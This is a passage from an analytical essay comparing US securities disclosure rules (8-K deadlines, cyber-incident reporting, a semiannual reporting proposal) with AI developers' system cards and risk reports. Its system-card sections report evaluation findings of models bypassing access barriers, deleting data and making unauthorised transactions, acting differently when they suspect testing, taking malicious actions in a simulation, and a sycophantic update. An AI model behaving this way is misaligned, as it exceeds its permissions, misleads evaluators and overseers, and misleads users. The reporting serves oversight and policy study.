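Many companies did not need the full four days. The largest tenth in the sample filed more than half of their 8-Ks on the day of the event and more than 70 percent within a day. A shorter deadline would probably be little burden for such companies, at least for simple events. Another approach is to keep the deadline but stop insiders from trading before disclosure. Mondaq's *Bills introduced to address 8-K trading gap* describes Senator Chris Van Hollen's work on a ban that would start when a company decides that an event is material and needs disclosure.

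In AI, a reporting gap would mainly harm users who keep relying on a model after its developer has found a serious fault. Share returns cannot measure that harm, and a trading ban would not reduce it.

### No duty to disclose everything

US law does not require companies to disclose every material fact as soon as they learn it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned a company's silence about a new rule that threatened part of its business. A Macquarie subsidiary stored No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3 percent sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations shipping agency adopted a 0.5 percent sulfur limit for ships' fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil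 had declined, and its share price fell 41 percent.

Moab Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that Macquarie should have discussed the limit in its periodic reports because companies must describe known trends and uncertainties there. The Court unanimously held that even if a company breaks this requirement, investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) unless the omission made something the company did say misleading. It quoted *Basic*: "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading". The SEC can still punish the omission.

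The Court contrasted this with Section 11 of the 1933 Act, which makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of a registration statement. The law is therefore still stricter about silence at an offering than between offerings, despite the shift towards periodic reports.

Some other duties require early disclosure. A company cannot lawfully sell or buy back its own shares while hiding material news from the people it trades with. If it tells selected analysts or investors something material, Regulation FD requires it to tell everyone. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq also expect listed companies to release material news promptly, with exceptions, but shareholders generally cannot sue to enforce these exchange rules.

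The European Union and Australia start from a general duty to disclose. Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires an issuer to publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible. Inside information means precise, non-public information that would probably have a significant effect on the price of the issuer's securities. Listing Rule 3.1 of the Australian exchange, ASX, requires a company to tell the exchange immediately once it becomes aware of information that a reasonable person would expect to have a material effect on the price or value of its securities.

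Suppose a customer that provides 30 percent of a manufacturer's sales writes on 10 September that it will halve its orders, as its contract allows. No Form 8-K item covers this, because nobody has ended or amended the contract. If the manufacturer is a large US company, its 10-Q for the quarter is due on 9 November, 60 days after the letter. In Australia or the EU, it would probably have to publish the news at once, or within a day or so.

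Both general duties have exceptions because immediate disclosure can damage a company needlessly. For example, ASX lets a company withhold information about an incomplete negotiation as long as the information stays confidential and a reasonable person would not expect its disclosure. An EU issuer can delay publication to protect its legitimate interests if it keeps the information secret and meets a further condition about not misleading the public. Since June 2026, EU issuers have had to publish only the final event of a long process such as a merger negotiation, not the intermediate steps. The same reform provides for a non-exhaustive list of these final events, which makes the open standard a little more like a list.

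A closed list is easier to follow and to enforce. Everyone can see whether a chief executive has left, and a company does not have to apply the probability and magnitude test in *Basic* to every piece of news. But the regulator has to foresee which events will matter. The SEC's 2004 list had no item for cyberattacks, and one was not added until 2023. A nineteen-year delay would be far too long for AI, where the important kinds of event can change within months. A short list combined with a general duty to report anything similarly serious would cover unforeseen events better, though developers and regulators would then argue about what counts as similar.

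### Cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05

Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K covers cybersecurity incidents, but the company must judge whether an incident is material. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that a company must file an 8-K within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely impact.

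The four business days start when the company decides that a cyberattack is material, which gives it time to investigate first. On the day it finds an intruder, it may not know what the intruder took. If it discovers the attack on Monday 1 June 2026 and decides on Friday 12 June that the attack is material, the report is due on Thursday 18 June, 17 days after the discovery.

A company could put off the decision, so Item 1.05 requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering an incident. When the SEC adopted the rule, it gave an example of unreasonable delay: a board committee deliberately meeting later than it normally would. The rule sets no fixed limit, however, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether three weeks of investigation was reasonable.

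The US Attorney General can postpone disclosure for up to 30 days by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can then extend the postponement by another 30 days and, in extraordinary cases involving national security, by a further 60.

AT&T used this provision in 2024. On 19 April the company learned that someone claimed to have copied its call records. It found that the intruder had taken files between 14 and 25 April from a workspace on another company's cloud platform. The files contained records of calls and texts, though not their contents, for nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers over about six months of 2022. The Department of Justice approved a delay on 9 May and again on 5 June. AT&T filed its 8-K on 12 July, 84 days after it first heard of the theft.

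In that filing, AT&T said the incident had not materially affected its operations and that it did not expect a material effect on its finances. This may well have been correct for a company of its size. But the records showed whom tens of millions of people had called or texted, and the incident mattered to those people for reasons largely unrelated to AT&T's earnings.

Starting the clock at the company's decision would also have delayed the June notice in the invented AI case. The developer made its discovery on 9 June, so the notice was due on 15 June. If the clock had started only when the developer decided that the finding was serious, and it had repeated the tests until Friday 26 June before deciding, the notice would have been due on 2 July. The extra time might have produced a better notice, but the model would have stayed in use with an incorrect system card. To avoid this trade-off,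 a rule could require a brief notice soon after discovery and a fuller one after the investigation.

### The record since December 2023

Larger companies had to comply with Item 1.05 from December 2023, and many of the first filings concerned incidents that the company had not found to be material. Microsoft filed one on 19 January 2024, a week after it detected that state-backed hackers had been reading the email of some senior executives and other staff. It said the incident had had no material impact on its operations, and that it had not yet decided whether it would materially affect its finances. In March it amended the filing to say that the hackers had used what they stole to reach, or try to reach, source code and internal systems.

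Filing early protects a company in Microsoft's position from accusations of delay and gets the news to investors. But if companies report every serious-looking attack under Item 1.05, "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", readers can no longer tell which ones matter. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, encouraged companies to use a different item for incidents they had found immaterial or had not yet assessed, such as Item 8.01, the optional item for other events, which has no deadline. His guidance did not change the rule, and AT&T still used Item 1.05 two months later.

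Compliance Hub's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* counts 54 companies that filed 80 8-Ks about cybersecurity incidents between December 2023 and early 2025, 26 of them under Item 1.05. The count comes from a compliance website and is best treated as approximate, but it is small given that several thousand companies file 8-Ks. Few attacks may be material to a whole company, or companies may be slow to decide that an attack is material. These explanations can't be distinguished from the number of filings alone.

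Companies have used both items in more recent filings. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a vendor of SEC filing data, describes a 2026 filing in which Upbound Group used Item 8.01 for incidents it considered "not material" on current facts, and promised to reassess them under Item 1.05 if the facts changed. River Financial Corp filed under Item 1.05 on 25 June 2026 and then amended its report three times. Under Item 1.05, a company can file before it knows an incident's full impact, but it must amend its report to add the missing information within four business days of obtaining it.

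Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected to the rule when the SEC adopted it in July 2023, according to a legal commentary on LexBlog. In May 2025, banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC to rescind it. According to RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules*, they argued that the rule added to an already complex set of reporting duties, could force companies to disclose attacks that were still under way, and gave ransomware groups something to exploit.

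Criminals can use a disclosure deadline to pressure their victims. In November 2023, before companies had to comply with Item 1.05, the ransomware group ALPHV complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had not reported an attack that ALPHV itself had carried out. However, the company decides when the four business days begin, and Item 1.05 does not require technical details that would hinder its response.

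The petition drew comments from the National Association of Manufacturers and from a group that included Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America, according to the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025). In January 2026, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins asked for comments on reforming Regulation S-K, the rules on what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. Five of the associations tried again with a joint letter on 10 April, according to Gharia's *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (2026). They asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and the annual disclosures on cyber risk, or to narrow both and give companies more legal protection for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity.

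Without Item 1.05, companies could still disclose material incidents under the general principles that applied before 2023, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026). But those principles do not set a deadline of four business days, so a company with no other reason to disclose an incident could often wait for its next periodic report.

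Item 1.05 was still in use in summer 2026. The SEC's July agenda planned a proposal on Regulation S-K for the autumn, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC's Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*. Some commenters wanted the proposal to include a general materiality test, so that companies could leave out immaterial information even where a specific line of the rules required it. By mid-November the SEC had proposed to cut disclosures on executive pay, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*. Repealing Item 1.05 would require a proposal, a comment period and a final vote, so a quick repeal is unlikely, but the item's long-term future is uncertain.

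As a fallback, the associations asked the SEC to define an incident by its actual impact, as US banking regulators do in their notification rule. Under that rule, unlike Item 1.05, a bank must confidentially notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred. The regulator can then respond during the attack without the notice giving the attackers any information. Because the notice also leaves the bank's customers and investors uninformed, a public report needs to follow once disclosure is safe.

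## The 2026 dispute over quarterly reporting

Companies can usually wait until their next periodic report to disclose news that no item on Form 8-K covers, so the frequency of those reports determines how long investors may go without it. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies replace their three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q with one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S.

A company would choose once a year by ticking a box on its 10-K or registration statement, and could not switch during the year, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). The 10-S would contain the same kinds of accounts and discussion as a 10-Q but cover six months, and it would have the same deadlines, 40 or 45 days after the period ends. Companies would still file a 10-K once a year.

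With half-yearly reports, the manufacturer whose main customer halved its orders on 10 September could wait 172 days to disclose this, until its 10-K on 1 March, instead of 60 days with quarterly reports.

### Earlier changes of frequency

The SEC took 35 years to settle on quarterly reports. According to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the release that explains the proposal, companies have filed annual reports on Form 10-K since 1935. In 1946 the SEC began requiring many of them to report quarterly sales. It proposed adding quarterly profits in 1952 but never adopted the change, and in 1953 it dropped the sales requirement.

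From 1955, companies filed a half-yearly report on Form 9-K, due 45 days after the period ended. It contained only a few lines from the income statement, such as sales, tax and net income, and had no detailed balance sheet or discussion by management.

The SEC replaced it with the 10-Q in 1970, a year after the Wheat Report had recommended regular quarterly reports. The SEC wanted detailed figures to back up the news that companies were already announcing, and "uniform standards" for all of them. The 10-Q's requirements have grown since then. For example, a 1999 rule change required an outside accountant to review the quarterly accounts.

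The 10-S would contain far more than the old 9-K, so experience from 1955 to 1970 is weak evidence of how well it would work. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, raises a more current concern, that more options may leave the market less standardised. If two competitors chose different schedules, an investor comparing them in late November could have September figures for one and only June figures for the other.

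### The arguments on each side

The most certain benefit is lower cost. The SEC estimates that three 10-Qs cost a company about $330,000 a year on average and that one 10-S would cost about $132,000, a saving of $198,000 (National Law Review). Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* reports the SEC's total saving for all switching companies as $394 million a year. At $198,000 per company, that implies roughly 2,000 companies would switch.

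Supporters also argue that quarterly reports encourage short-termism, in which managers put off research, maintenance or hiring to make the next results look better. FCLTGlobal, a nonprofit that promotes long-term investment, called the proposal a meaningful step against this problem. JPMorgan and Nasdaq have also welcomed it. In a 2019 Nasdaq survey cited in the SEC's release, 75 percent of 183 listed companies thought that they or their investors would benefit from half-yearly reports. Companies have an interest in filing less, so the survey is weak evidence that investors would benefit.

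The accounting calendar matters little for some companies. The SEC gives the example of a biotechnology company with no revenue, whose investors mostly follow its clinical trials and regulatory approvals. Two scholars quoted in NC State Poole College's *Do We Need Mandatory Quarterly Reporting?* add that companies could still publish updates whenever they liked, and that quarterly reports contain a lot of repetitive or irrelevant material.

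Voluntary updates would not fully replace the 10-Q, though. The form rarely contains surprising results, because companies often announce their earnings before they file it. According to Rice Business' *10Q rarely breaks earnings news so why keep it*, its value is as a standardised, reviewed record that keeps companies comparable and accountable. The article still favours making the form optional over abolishing it.

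Opponents worry most about the longer gaps between reports. The American Accounting Association told the SEC that accounting problems could go undetected for longer and cost more to fix, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street regulator should stick to quarterly reports, investor groups say*. In a survey by the Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers, 62 percent of respondents rated quarterly reports highly important and 29 percent moderately important. Only 14 firms took part, but they manage $6.1 trillion. Financial advisers' groups also warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and clients, according to Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026).

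The SEC acknowledged that some investors could end up less well informed and that monitoring of companies could weaken. It also noted that directors and employees might hold unpublished information for longer, which could shorten the periods when their company lets them trade. Some companies might keep quarterly reports for that reason alone.

The SEC hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to go public or stay public. The US has about 4,700 exchange-listed companies, down from roughly 7,800 in 1997, according to A&O Shearman. But NASAA (2026), an association of state and provincial securities regulators, objected that the SEC had not properly identified why public markets were lagging, and so had not shown that the proposal would help. A saving of $198,000 could matter to a very small company, but it is 0.02 percent of the market value of a $1 billion company and is unlikely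 to decide whether a company that size lists its shares.

### What studies of frequency have found

The best-known evidence for short-termism comes from the earlier US changes. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, studied companies between 1950 and 1970 as they moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports. Yearly investment at companies that began to report more often fell by between 1 and 2 percent of total assets, relative to similar companies that did not.

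Lower investment can be good if managers had been wasting money, but Kraft and colleagues concluded that short-termism was the more likely explanation. The effect is large compared with the cost of filing, and if it still held, it would be the strongest argument for the SEC's proposal. However, the study measured what happened over fifty years ago, when companies began reporting more often. Reporting less often today might not reverse the effect, because analysts could still expect quarterly earnings.

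More recently, the UK required listed companies to publish quarterly statements from 2007 until it dropped the requirement in 2014. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found that neither introducing nor dropping the requirement had a significant effect on corporate investment. Fewer than 10 percent of the companies had stopped quarterly reporting by the end of 2015. The UK statements could be brief and mostly narrative, so adding or removing them was a smaller change than adding or removing a 10-Q.

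The SEC treats the evidence from the UK and Singapore as support for its proposal, because reporting frequency does not seem to have affected investment there. Some commenters think the two countries' experience counts against the proposal, according to Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who tracks the comment letters. They point out that Singapore is moving back towards more frequent reports, and they associate half-yearly reporting in the UK with hidden wrongdoing and lower trading volumes.

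The SEC's reading also weakens its own case. If reporting frequency has no effect on investment, half-yearly reports will not fix short-termism, and the main remaining benefit is the saving on paperwork. That saving could be smaller than the SEC expects. If only 10 percent of the 4,700 listed companies switched, as in the UK, they would save about $93 million a year, less than a quarter of the total the SEC expects.

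Less frequent reports could also raise the cost of capital, the return that investors demand for holding a company's shares. Investors pay less for shares if they suspect that other traders know more. Fu, Kraft and Zhang (2012), in *Financial reporting frequency, information asymmetry, and the cost of equity*, used US data from 1951 to 1973 and found that more frequent reports reduced both this gap in knowledge and the cost of equity. They found similar results among companies that had been forced to change how often they reported.

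A tiny increase in the cost of capital would outweigh the saving at most companies. At a company with $500 million of equity, an increase of 0.04 percentage points would cost shareholders about $200,000 a year, slightly more than the company saves on filings. No study can reliably measure an effect that small. At a company with $10 million of equity, the increase would have to be about 2 percentage points to outweigh the saving, so the smallest companies have the most to gain from the option.

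### The comment letters

The SEC last asked for views on reporting frequency in 2018, and Zach's *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting 2018 Comment Letter Tracker (S7-26-18)* (2026) lists 89 letters in response, mostly from institutions. By the 6 July 2026 deadline, the new proposal had drawn more than 63,000 individual letters, and over 66,000 more people had signed form letters, according to Mondaq's *Semiannual Reporting*. About 99 percent of the individual letters opposed the change.

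The count kept rising as the SEC posted more letters. Roland (2026) reports in *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* that Zach's tracker had more than 170,000 original letters by 8 August, with 99.5 percent opposed. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), from the campaign page Keep It Quarterly, puts the total above 200,000 and calls it the largest response in SEC history.

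*SEC Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal Tracker (S7-2026-15)* (Zach, 2026) classifies the letters using three instances of the AI model Claude, each with different instructions, and settles disagreements by majority vote. Zach checked 137 early letters with a ChatGPT model, which gave the same overall result for 132 of them. The method may misread some letters that take qualified positions, but errors on that scale could not make an even split look like 99 percent opposition.

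The letters do not show what investors in general think, because people with strong views are more likely to write and campaigns make writing easy. Keep It Quarterly tells readers a letter takes two minutes and encourages those who have already written to write again. Of the 273 letters that Zach had classified in May, about 88 percent opposed the proposal, 9 supported it and the rest wanted changes, so opposition was less uniform than in the later count.

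The number of comment letters does not decide a rule, and the detailed objections may matter more. In November, four Wharton School professors concluded that the proposal overstated the benefits and understated the harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

The SEC had not adopted a final rule as of 23 November 2026, when its *Comments on Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting* still described the rule as a proposal and listed staff meetings about it as late as 2 November. A&O Shearman doubts that all of Chairman Atkins's reforms will survive a change of administration, so even if the SEC adopts the rule, companies that switch to semiannual reporting may have to switch back.

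### How long news waits

The effect of a reporting schedule on delay is easy to calculate. Suppose each report covers an interval of T days and appears L days after the interval ends. An event on the first day of the interval waits T + L days, and one on the last day waits only L days. If events are spread evenly over the interval, the average wait is halfway between the two:

average wait = T/2 + L

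A quarter has about 91 days, so with a 40-day deadline the average wait before news is reported is about 46 + 40, or 86 days. With half-yearly reporting, the period is about 182 days and the average wait is 91 + 40, or 131 days, which is the longest possible wait under the quarterly schedule.

These figures make both schedules look slightly better than they are, because companies report the last part of the year in the 10-K, which the largest companies file after 60 days. The table adjusts for this.

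| Schedule | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, every report after 40 days | 86 days | 131 days |
| Half-yearly, every report after 40 days | 131 days | 223 days |
| Quarterly, with the 10-K after 60 days | 91 days | 151 days |
| Half-yearly, with the 10-K after 60 days | 141 days | 243 days |

The calculation assumes that companies use all the time allowed and disclose nothing earlier, so it overstates the wait for anything that appears in an 8-K or an earnings announcement. It is most accurate for facts that a company would rather not publicise.

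The added delay from half-yearly reporting also varies with the date of the event, which an average doesn't show. In the hypothetical AI case, a half-yearly report would disclose the loosened filter and the June discovery on the same day as a quarterly report would. But the stronger model that the developer started using internally in July would first appear in a periodic report in mid-February instead of mid-November.

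### Compared with the pace of AI

Anthropic issues Risk Reports every three to six months, and SB 53 requires reports every three months. Both intervals fall within the range of the SEC's two schedules. AI models change faster than most listed companies do. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that the median time a model spent at the top of its capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests, was about seven weeks.

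Seven weeks (49 days) is well short of the average 86-day wait for quarterly reports. If developers disclosed new abilities only in those reports, a model would often have lost its lead before the public learned what it could do. With half-yearly reports, the lead could have changed twice by then.

The finding is a stronger argument for publishing test results at release, as system cards do, than for requiring company-wide reports every seven weeks or at any other particular interval. The lead changes when any company releases a better model, so a single developer's models and safeguards may change much more slowly. The index also measures capability, and a model can lose first place without becoming less dangerous or widely used. A hospital that still relies on a March model in August needs accurate information about it, even if three better models have appeared since.

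More frequent reports would not remove the delay unless developers also finished them faster. Even monthly reports would leave an average wait of 55 days if each took 40 days to prepare. To reach an average of 49 days with the same preparation time, a developer would have to report every 18 days. If it could publish within 10 days, it could report every 78 days and reach the same average.

Ten days is probably long enough to list what has changed, but too short to assess all of a developer's models thoroughly. A developer could publish the full assessment twice a year and a brief update every month, much as companies in 1946 reported their sales each quarter and their full accounts once a year. If developers had 10 days to prepare each update, a change would appear on the list about 25 days after it happened, on average.

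## System cards: disclosure tied to a model's release

A system card spares readers the wait for a periodic report, but the invented model's card was out of date within three months.

### What OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. The card opens with a summary of the main safety findings, including that Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less evidence of misbehaviour than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

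Many of the tests give the model a chance to misbehave and count how often it does. In one, the model is doing office work and meets a barrier it should respect, such as an access error. Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19 percent of runs and Sol in 64 percent. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had a monitor flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

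Some of that improvement could be because Astra recognised that it was being tested. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still drew about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in three areas. A model that reaches either level needs stronger safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. It reached High in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement.

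For biology, High means a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI relies partly on four sets of laboratory questions, with thresholds based on the scores of human experts.

| Questions about | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
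| Practical knowledge that experts seldom write down | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal can hide knowledge. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes to get an upper limit on what Astra knows. Astra passes three of the four thresholds with this adjustment and only two on its raw scores. Anyone comparing Astra with another company's model would need to know how each developer treated refusals.

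The Critical rating in cybersecurity rests partly on a test in which OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without hints. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. In separate tests, the security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The rating was evidently a judgement, and readers can see the evidence for and against it.

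The safeguards include training the model to refuse, classifiers that block dangerous answers, and a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause its work. Only vetted users get the more advanced security functions. OpenAI also lists gaps, including that the monitor does not cover one of the interfaces developers use and that harm can occur before it intervenes.

Outside testers added some of the most useful findings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The institute could not tell how much Astra's actions were influenced by a correct guess that the targets were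 simulated.

The card gives the least detail about the decision to release the model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders determined that the safeguards were sufficient. They had an internal report with details unsuitable for publication, such as information that attackers could use. OpenAI also writes that it will not let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit" without new evidence of good behaviour, but it does not state the limit. Readers can therefore follow most of the evidence without learning what result would have stopped the launch.

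### How the card compares with a prospectus

The SEC decides what a prospectus must contain, but OpenAI chose the tests in the Astra card, and it changed several of them. It dropped its earlier cybersecurity tests because recent models were scoring close to the maximum, and it warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable. It also retired a biology test after some versions of the model inferred the number of correct answers from a label in the test environment. These are good reasons, but the changes make it harder to compare models across cards, somewhat as investors would find it harder to compare a company's results if it redefined revenue every year, even if it explained each change.

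Developers also differ in how much they publish. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's system card for an earlier model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that outsiders decide what developers' transparency reports contain. The paper examined similar reports from social media companies, which were difficult to compare because each platform largely decided what to measure and how. It recommended a uniform set of indicators, drawn from a list of 100, with a stated method for each figure. The proposal was for periodic reports, but a fixed list of contents would work just as well for a document due at release.

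A larger difference is that SEC staff review the registration statement before a first offering can go ahead, while OpenAI did not have to get an agency's comments on the Astra card before launch. SEC staff usually send their first comments within about four weeks, and they check the disclosure without judging whether the shares are a good investment. A four-week review of every card would take up more than half of the seven weeks a model typically spends in the lead, so it would be easier to justify for models that reach a level such as Critical than for all models.

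Underwriters can be liable for the whole of a prospectus, but Astra's outside testers were responsible only for their own work, and some had little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the model's output so often included suspicions that it was being tested. The UK institute did not finish testing whether monitors could catch Astra misbehaving while it worked as an agent.

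*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called for a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish information and third-party evaluators and protected whistleblowers help to test it. The Astra card partly follows this approach, since OpenAI published unflattering findings about its model. But a developer that chooses its testers and sets their schedule has much more control over the testing than a company has over an SEC review.

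Most recent attempts to score developers' disclosures either look beyond system cards or assess related documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' standing safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

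The scores measure whether a company wrote down a commitment, not whether it kept it. The benchmark is also demanding for such a young industry. The results still matter for system cards, because a card compares a model with thresholds that the framework defines. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. If a framework defines a threshold only with a word like "severe", readers cannot check a card's conclusion even if the card reports every test accurately.

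The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores companies on 100 indicators covering subjects such as training data, safety and how people use the models. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and included new companies, so the fall alone does not show that the same companies became more secretive. Neither study gives a completeness score for system cards alone.

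### The case for reporting at release

Before release, a developer can still delay a model, restrict who gets it or add a safeguard. Afterwards, customers build products on it, and withdrawing it breaks those products. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the files needed to run it, it cannot recall them. For these open-weight models, a report published a month after release may help defenders but comes too late to affect the decision to release.

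Users also need the facts before they rely on a model. A bank deciding whether to let Astra handle payments can read that the model made unauthorised transactions in 4.3 percent of OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, even when it had a policy on when to ask for approval.

Outsiders can easily tell whether a system card is late because the model's release date is public. They usually can't tell whether a cybersecurity 8-K is late, because only the company knows when the filing period began. The developer also needs most of the test results to decide whether to release the model, so publishing them at release adds relatively little work.

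The argument that disclosure can change the release decision is weaker when the card appears on launch day, because outsiders have no time to object. Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI published an update on its safety work but left the fuller testing details for the card "at launch". In a first share offering, the company generally has to publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it begins presenting the shares to investors. If AI disclosure is meant to let outsiders influence a release, the card needs to be published similarly far in advance. Otherwise, it affects the decision mainly through the discipline of having to write the results down.

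In July 2025 Anthropic proposed making release-time disclosure a legal duty for large developers. Under its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a developer would publish a system card when it deploys a new model or adds "a substantial and new capability" to an existing one. The card would summarise the tests, the results and the safeguards that the developer's safety framework required. The developer could leave out trade secrets and dangerous details if it briefly identified and justified each omission. It would also have to confirm, before deployment, that it had put its safety framework into practice.

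The second trigger improves on release alone, but it would miss much of what happened to the invented model between March and July. Loosening a filter in May adds no capability, although it lets more people use an existing one. The June discovery concerns a new set of tools, which would probably count if the developer gave them to customers, but perhaps not if it had only tried them in-house. The July model would need a card only if "deployment" included internal use, and the proposal doesn't define the term.

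The proposal also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats plus serious harm from models that act against their users' and developers' intentions. This definition excludes a criminal using a model to hack into a hospital's systems. A company that disclosed only the minimum required could therefore have left out much of the evidence behind Astra's Critical rating, although the definition would still cover unauthorised attacks by the model itself.

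### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google had labelled the model experimental and said it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. But subscribers had access from the start, and free users got it within days. The label described Google's plans for the product and didn't affect whether people were already relying on it.

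The episode supports the claim that a release date makes lateness visible, since journalists and politicians could count the weeks. It also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's proposal, which gives developers 30 days to correct violations before penalties apply. That is generous for a document they should have finished before launch. Google's card would have arrived within the 30 days even if they had started at release.

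OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model was not at the frontier and so did not need one. This reasoning has some merit, because a weaker model adds less risk than the strongest one. But customers who use the weaker model still need to know how it behaves, and OpenAI decided for itself that it was exempt.

OpenAI's practice has since improved. When it released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September 2026, it added an appendix with results for each to the Astra card the same day. Anthropic has taken a similar shortcut for models below its best. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies in part on an earlier assessment of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic considers at least as capable overall. This works much like incorporation by reference in a prospectus, and gives less important models some disclosure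 without a second document of several hundred pages.

### When the model changes but its name does not

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without a new model name or a new system card. The updated version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It endorsed bad ideas and could feed anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

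A system card might not have helped much. In its account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that its standard tests and its trial with a sample of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's tests for approving updates did not cover sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the good results. A card based on those results would probably have given readers false reassurance. The problem was exposed when a very large number of people used the model, so a short note of what had changed on 25 April and a report of the failure soon after would have been more useful.

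It is also hard to say whether the update should have required a card. Under SB 53, a transparency report is due for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model as well as for a new one. A model in use is a combination of trained weights, written instructions, tools, filters and rules about who gets access, and a developer can alter any of these without changing the name. Figures in the Astra card show how much they matter:

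- OpenAI tested models on office tasks with and without a written policy on when to ask for approval. The policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 percent to 7.4 percent.
- With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a demonstration attack for a known software flaw. With the settings that OpenAI gives to vetted security workers, it completed 92 percent.

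Neither change alters the model's weights. A rule that defines "modified" as retrained would not cover either one, but a rule that counts every edit to the instructions might require developers to publish a new system card every week.

A model's name does not reliably show whether the underlying model or its safeguards differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model under two names, with different safeguards. According to a copy of an earlier card on an outside website, Anthropic also changed some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards without renaming the model, and amended the card to match.

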